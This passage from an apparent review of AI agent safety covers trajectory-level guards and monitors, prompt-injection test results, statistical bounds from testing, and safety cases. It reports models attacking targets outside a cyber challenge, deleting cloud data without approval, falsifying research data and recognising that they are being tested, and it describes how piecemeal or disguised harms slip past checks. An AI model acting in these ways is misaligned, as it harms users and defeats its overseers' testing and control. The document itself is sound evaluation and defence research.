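*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, a system that gives the model evidence of risk before it chooses each action, rather than judging the action after the model has proposed it. ReDiR runs the whole trajectory through a slightly modified copy of the model, which compresses the evidence into eight lists of numbers. ReDiR then adds these lists to the model's input.

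ReDiR collects trajectories in which a harmful task is spread over several requests, then gives the same model the whole task in one explicit request. The model recognises the harm more easily in this form, and its safe responses become the training targets for the original trajectories. This resembles a single round of DAgger in which the teacher is the same model, but sees the whole task stated explicitly. More capable teachers did worse. In a small test with 30 harmful tasks, no attack succeeded when the model learned from its own responses, but 37% succeeded when it learned from Kimi K2.5's.

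The training used 55 file-system tasks. On 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tools, attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time against three unprotected models and at most 6.8% of the time with ReDiR. The best competing defence, MAGE, which keeps separate safety notes and evaluates each proposed action, let 16% to 34% of attacks succeed. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE refused five. Zero refusals in 50 tasks is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

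The new tasks used unfamiliar tools but divided the harm in the same ways as the training tasks. ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, where the danger comes from injected instructions. With Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the attack success rate from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE lowered it to 1.2%, but the model completed only 69% of harmless tasks with MAGE, compared with 84% with no protection and 89% with ReDiR.

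*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps accumulated evidence in a readable record to protect research agents that work in stages, from choosing an idea to reviewing the finished paper. A warning from one stage stays on the record for later stages, and a language model judges each tool call in light of all previous calls. In tests with Qwen2.5-72B, SciTrace caught 63 of 80 sequences (78.8%) that a judge model considered unsafe as a whole but in which an earlier system had approved every call. It did worst in information science, catching 9 of 14. The danger there more often came from combining data than from making a substance. The checks made each run about 40% slower. All the tasks were high-risk, so the study provides no false-alarm rate for ordinary research.

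### Stopping at the right moment

These detection rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the guards. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a common standard for timing, although it tested general-purpose models as monitors, not the specialised guards above. Each of the benchmark's 1,139 trajectories has a turn where the first sign of danger appears and a later turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor should intervene after the first sign and before the harm.

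GPT-4o had the best result of 16 models, most of them now old. It stopped 68% of trajectories at an acceptable time, and in 41% it also identified the specific risk. GPT-4o had also drafted the labels, which may have favoured it, though human reviewers agreed with about 90% of them. On average, the models stopped too early in 47% of cases and too late in fewer than 1%. Pramod and colleagues also found that most badly timed alarms came early.

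Many early alarms seem to be reactions to particular words, so a monitor that reads the whole history may still base its decision on one word in it. When the researchers replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones and left the danger unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarm moved from too early to an acceptable time in 10% of all trajectories. For QwQ-32B, which had a similar rate of early alarms, this happened in only 2.4%.

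### Whether good behaviour carries over

Premise 3 covers histories unlike any in the training data, so it matters what a model learns from its examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

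Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' training on similar cases is an example of the narrow learning that Lindsey describes, and they got better results from training that taught reasons or showed good conduct in other settings. A model that has only learned to refuse certain emails may not protect a password when using a new tool, but it may do so if it has learned why it should protect the password. These results indicate which training tends to work better, but they do not identify the histories on which a given model will fail.

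Training and monitoring on whole trajectories can lower the failure rate and let safety checks use more of the relevant history. They do not establish premise 3, because the failure rate for a particular history can be high even when the average is low. Learned guards are therefore most dependable when added to hand-written rules, where they can block more actions but never approve one that the rules forbid.

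## What tests can support a claim about whole trajectories

Premise 3 of the proposition requires a check to be correct on every history that can arise, which no finite set of tests can show. Tests can support the weaker claim that at most a certain share of trajectories violate Φ. The most direct test is to run complete trajectories and count the violations.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs n independent trajectories, with tasks and users like those the agent will meet in practice, and none of them violates Φ. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

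p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 299 such trials for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Small samples easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000. This model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts.

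The formula also assumes independent trials. If 300 trajectories consist of ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and the task alone decides the outcome, the tester has only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%. The formula also assumes that the judge recognises every violation, and the bound doubles if the judge misses half of them.

### The same bound from single turns

Showing that at most 1% of 1,000-turn trajectories fail takes about 300 trajectories without a failure, or 300,000 turns. Testing single turns instead, each with a history already in place, takes about the same number. A trajectory's risk is at most the sum of its per-turn failure rates, so an average rate of 1%/1,000, or 0.001%, is enough to guarantee the 1% bound. Establishing that rate takes 3/0.00001 = 300,000 turns without a failure.

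Testing turns separately with prepared histories takes as many turns as testing whole trajectories, so it saves nothing. It also requires the prepared histories to be representative of those that will arise. In a whole trajectory, the agent produces its own history, whereas a prepared history usually comes from another model or the tester.

Testing turns separately can save work if most turns cannot cause harm. If a guard ensures that only 20 of the 1,000 turns could violate Φ, each of those 20 can have a failure rate as high as 0.05%, and about 6,000 clean tests are enough. The tester still needs realistic histories leading up to those turns.

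Testers can take realistic histories from past use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that continues real conversations with a new model. If the conversations are representative, coverage depends mostly on testing enough of them and having a judge sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its programming agent, Codex. It kept everything before the last turn of each conversation and had the new model produce that turn, with simulated tool results. A monitor flagged 34 of the new turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

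If every turn had Astra's rate, the risk over ten turns would be at most about 0.63%. But earlier models wrote the agent's turns in the recorded conversations. If Astra's problems tend to develop gradually over several of its own turns, a test that replaces only the last turn may not reveal them.

### Conditions for combining the results

A more ambitious approach is to test the agent in each state and calculate the risk of any trajectory from the results. A state summarizes the history, such as which files the agent has read and which permissions it holds. If ε is the highest failure rate in any state, the risk of any trajectory of T turns is at most εT. This bound depends on five conditions, and a tester can try to refute each one.

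The summary must capture everything in the history that affects the risk. To test this, one can run the agent many times from each of two histories with the same summary and compare the failure rates. About 2,300 runs from each history would detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% four times out of five. The five risk levels in SafetyDrift would probably fail such a test. Dhodapkar and Pishori found sharp points of no return in some types of task but not in others, so agents at the same risk level can have different chances of failure.

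The tests must also cover every state the agent can reach. A tester can run complete trajectories and look for states the tests left out. Even if none turns up, the next trajectory might contain one. The tester can estimate the chance of this by counting the states that appeared in only one trajectory. If there are 30 of these in 3,000 trajectories, the chance that the next trajectory contains a new state is at most about 30/3,000, or 1%.

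*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to kinds of failure testers have not yet seen, and derives an upper bound on their probability that stays valid whenever testers stop. Its simulations draw 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 recorded sessions with coding agents. Because the whole collection is available, one can calculate the true probability and compare it with the bound.

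A limit on the failure rate must hold in every state and after every history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show why in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, using tests of dangerous abilities in which the tester starts the agent at each step of a harmful task and the safe result is for the agent to fail. Suppose that some hidden factor, such as an unusually skilled user, makes every step succeed in 1% of attempts at the whole task, and that every step fails in the rest. Tested separately, each step succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates for a two-step task gives 0.01%, but the true rate is 1%. A tester could discover this by letting the agent continue after a success and checking whether the next step is then more likely to succeed.

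Bounding the failure rate in each state takes many tests. To be 95% confident that none of 100 states has a failure rate above 0.001%, a tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure in each, or 30 million in total. That is 100 times the number of turns in the 300 complete trajectories, but the resulting bound would cover every route through the states, not only the typical ones.

Only memory included in the summary may pass between sessions. A tester can put a harmless marker, such as an invented project name, into one session and look for it in later ones. A more sensitive test runs the same session after different earlier sessions and compares the results.

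Memory can also pass through other agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for delegating tasks between agents. Any authenticated program with a valid identifier can join a shared conversation, read its history or influence later tasks. A summary of one agent's actions would miss these interactions.

Finally, harm must be defined so that the whole trajectory satisfies Φ whenever every turn passes its check. A tester can refute this with one trajectory in which every turn passes but a person who examines the whole finds a violation. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a 5G mobile network and repeatedly takes capacity from the emergency services. Each change passes the local checks, but together the changes make the network miss its required recovery time. Nobody has attacked the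 agent, and more tests of single changes would not reveal the problem.

### Opponents who adapt

A bound from random sampling applies to typical users, not to an opponent who looks for the rare conversations in which the model fails.

Testers therefore also attack the model and count how often they succeed within a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 prompt injection attacks collected in earlier competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement against known attacks, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the success rate of new ones, because the best attacker does at least as well as the best attack in the test.

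Hiring a random sample of attackers would give a bound for similar people with similar amounts of time, but not for the most capable attacker outside the sample. In principle, the five conditions would cover every attacker, since the bound would hold for every route through the states. But the summary would have to include the user's latest message, and nobody can test every possible message. A guarantee against every attacker is more realistic for rules that software enforces regardless of what the model does.

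### Longer tasks and rarer failures

Tests of 1,000-turn trajectories don't bound the chance of failure on later turns without a further assumption. If the failure rate per turn does not rise, a 1% bound on the chance of failure over 1,000 turns becomes about 2% over 2,000. This assumption did not hold for OpenAI's long-running internal model, which became worse at remembering its instructions on long runs.

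The risk can also grow faster than the number of attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, where the agent has failed all ten tests at each step. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which at that rate have a probability of about 0.006%. The risk of completing the task then stays below 1% for up to 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that bound for only 10 attempts.

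As long as the risk is small, doubling a large number of attempts roughly doubles it in the first case and multiplies it by about 16 in the second. A developer who lets an agent save its work therefore has to recalculate the bound, even if the model and the task stay the same.

Very rare failures require too many trials to test directly, since bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trajectories without a violation. Testers can sometimes estimate lower rates by dividing a failure into stages. If one run in 50 reaches the first stage, one in 50 of those reaches the second, and one in 50 of those ends in a violation, the overall rate is one in 125,000. But the later runs have to start from states the agent reached by itself. If the tester prepares those states, they may lack the hidden factor that got the agent there, as in the two-step example.

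### Changes that make earlier tests obsolete

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines the system under test as the combination of the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users. Changing any of these can change how the agent behaves, so a test result applies to the combination as a whole.

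A few words in the instructions can greatly change a test's results. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, with internet access apparently left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

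A new version of a model can also lose a behaviour that earlier versions had. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the separate biological classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, though earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. All variants with the full production safeguards also refused every request, so a test of the complete system would not have shown that one layer had stopped working.

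Tools can change without the developer's knowledge. Lotfi and colleagues describe an email tool called postmark-mcp that behaved correctly for fifteen releases before someone added a line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an attacker. Tests of those fifteen releases could not have detected the added line.

Developers rarely repeat every test after a change, and often argue by comparison instead. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable evidence if the comparison covers the histories that matter, but averages can hide changes. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, notes that paired runs of two versions do not limit the error after each history, because errors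 after different histories can cancel out. For example, a new version might leak less in email tasks and more in calendar tasks while its overall rate stays the same.

### What system cards measure

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025, OpenAI adopted a set of multi-turn test conversations, first for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5. But a test that grades only the last reply measures the failure rate for that reply, not for the whole conversation.

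OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This criterion reflects the risk from a persistent attacker more closely than an average over single attempts would.

OpenAI reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with the policy in its simulated conversations about mental health. This percentage does not determine how many conversations are safe throughout. If each conversation has 20 messages from the model and 1% of all messages are unsafe, the share of conversations with an unsafe message can be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

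Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm scores whole conversations, but its margin of error of 14 points implies a sample of roughly 50 conversations, if it is an ordinary 95% margin. Even if the model passed all 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organises much of its evidence by type of danger, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also covers safeguards, monitoring after release and independent external tests. Tests of dangerous abilities may involve long tasks, but they measure whether the model can do something dangerous, not how often it causes harm in ordinary use.

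A result of zero or nearly zero in these documents is easy to misread. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In Google's, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula for independent trials.

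Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a research task in which it could falsify data. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm this would cause. For the second set, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

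### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "at most 1% of tasks leak confidential data", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by tests, proofs or stated assumptions. How to combine the evidence depends on how the parts can fail. If a failure of any one part causes harm, the failure rates add up. If harm requires several safeguards to fail together, multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

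Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of attacks and a guard misses 2%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.1% of attacks. But an attack that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the guard. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* concludes only that the joint failure rate is between 0 and 2%, so the model's refusals may not lower the worst-case bound. Testing the guard on the attacks that got past the model would show how well the two safeguards work together.

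Huang proposes a ledger for tracking such evidence. For each requirement, the ledger records whether a method gives an exact guarantee, a result for a particular set of tests, a bound on the risk, or only a description. It then classifies the requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer service agent from τ²-bench. The benchmark's check of the outcome marked 231 runs as failures. Adding a rule checker, a simplified check of whether the agent's reasons still held, and a monitor trained to predict failure raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Huang does not count the remaining 49 runs as safe, since a failure may have escaped all four methods.

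The proposal most directly addresses what information a check needs. Huang proves that a check can be correct in every case only if the information it receives determines the answer. However, software produces the record of the agent's reasons by interpreting the conversation, and the software's accuracy remains an assumption.

The proposal does not meet the other conditions for a general bound on trajectories. The 456 runs are not a random sample from a specified deployment, so they do not provide a failure rate for any deployment. The evaluation also does not measure failure rates for each state. Most of the requirements concern single runs, so memory that passes between runs needs separate treatment. The ledger covers only harms that someone has written down as requirements, so an agent that misleads a customer with selected true facts could pass every check.

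The exception is a prohibition that software enforces before each tool call. It holds for every run if all relevant calls pass through that software. In the password example, a company could therefore list "no outside email after reading credentials" as established, but would have to list "no email misleads a customer" as unaddressed until it could test it.
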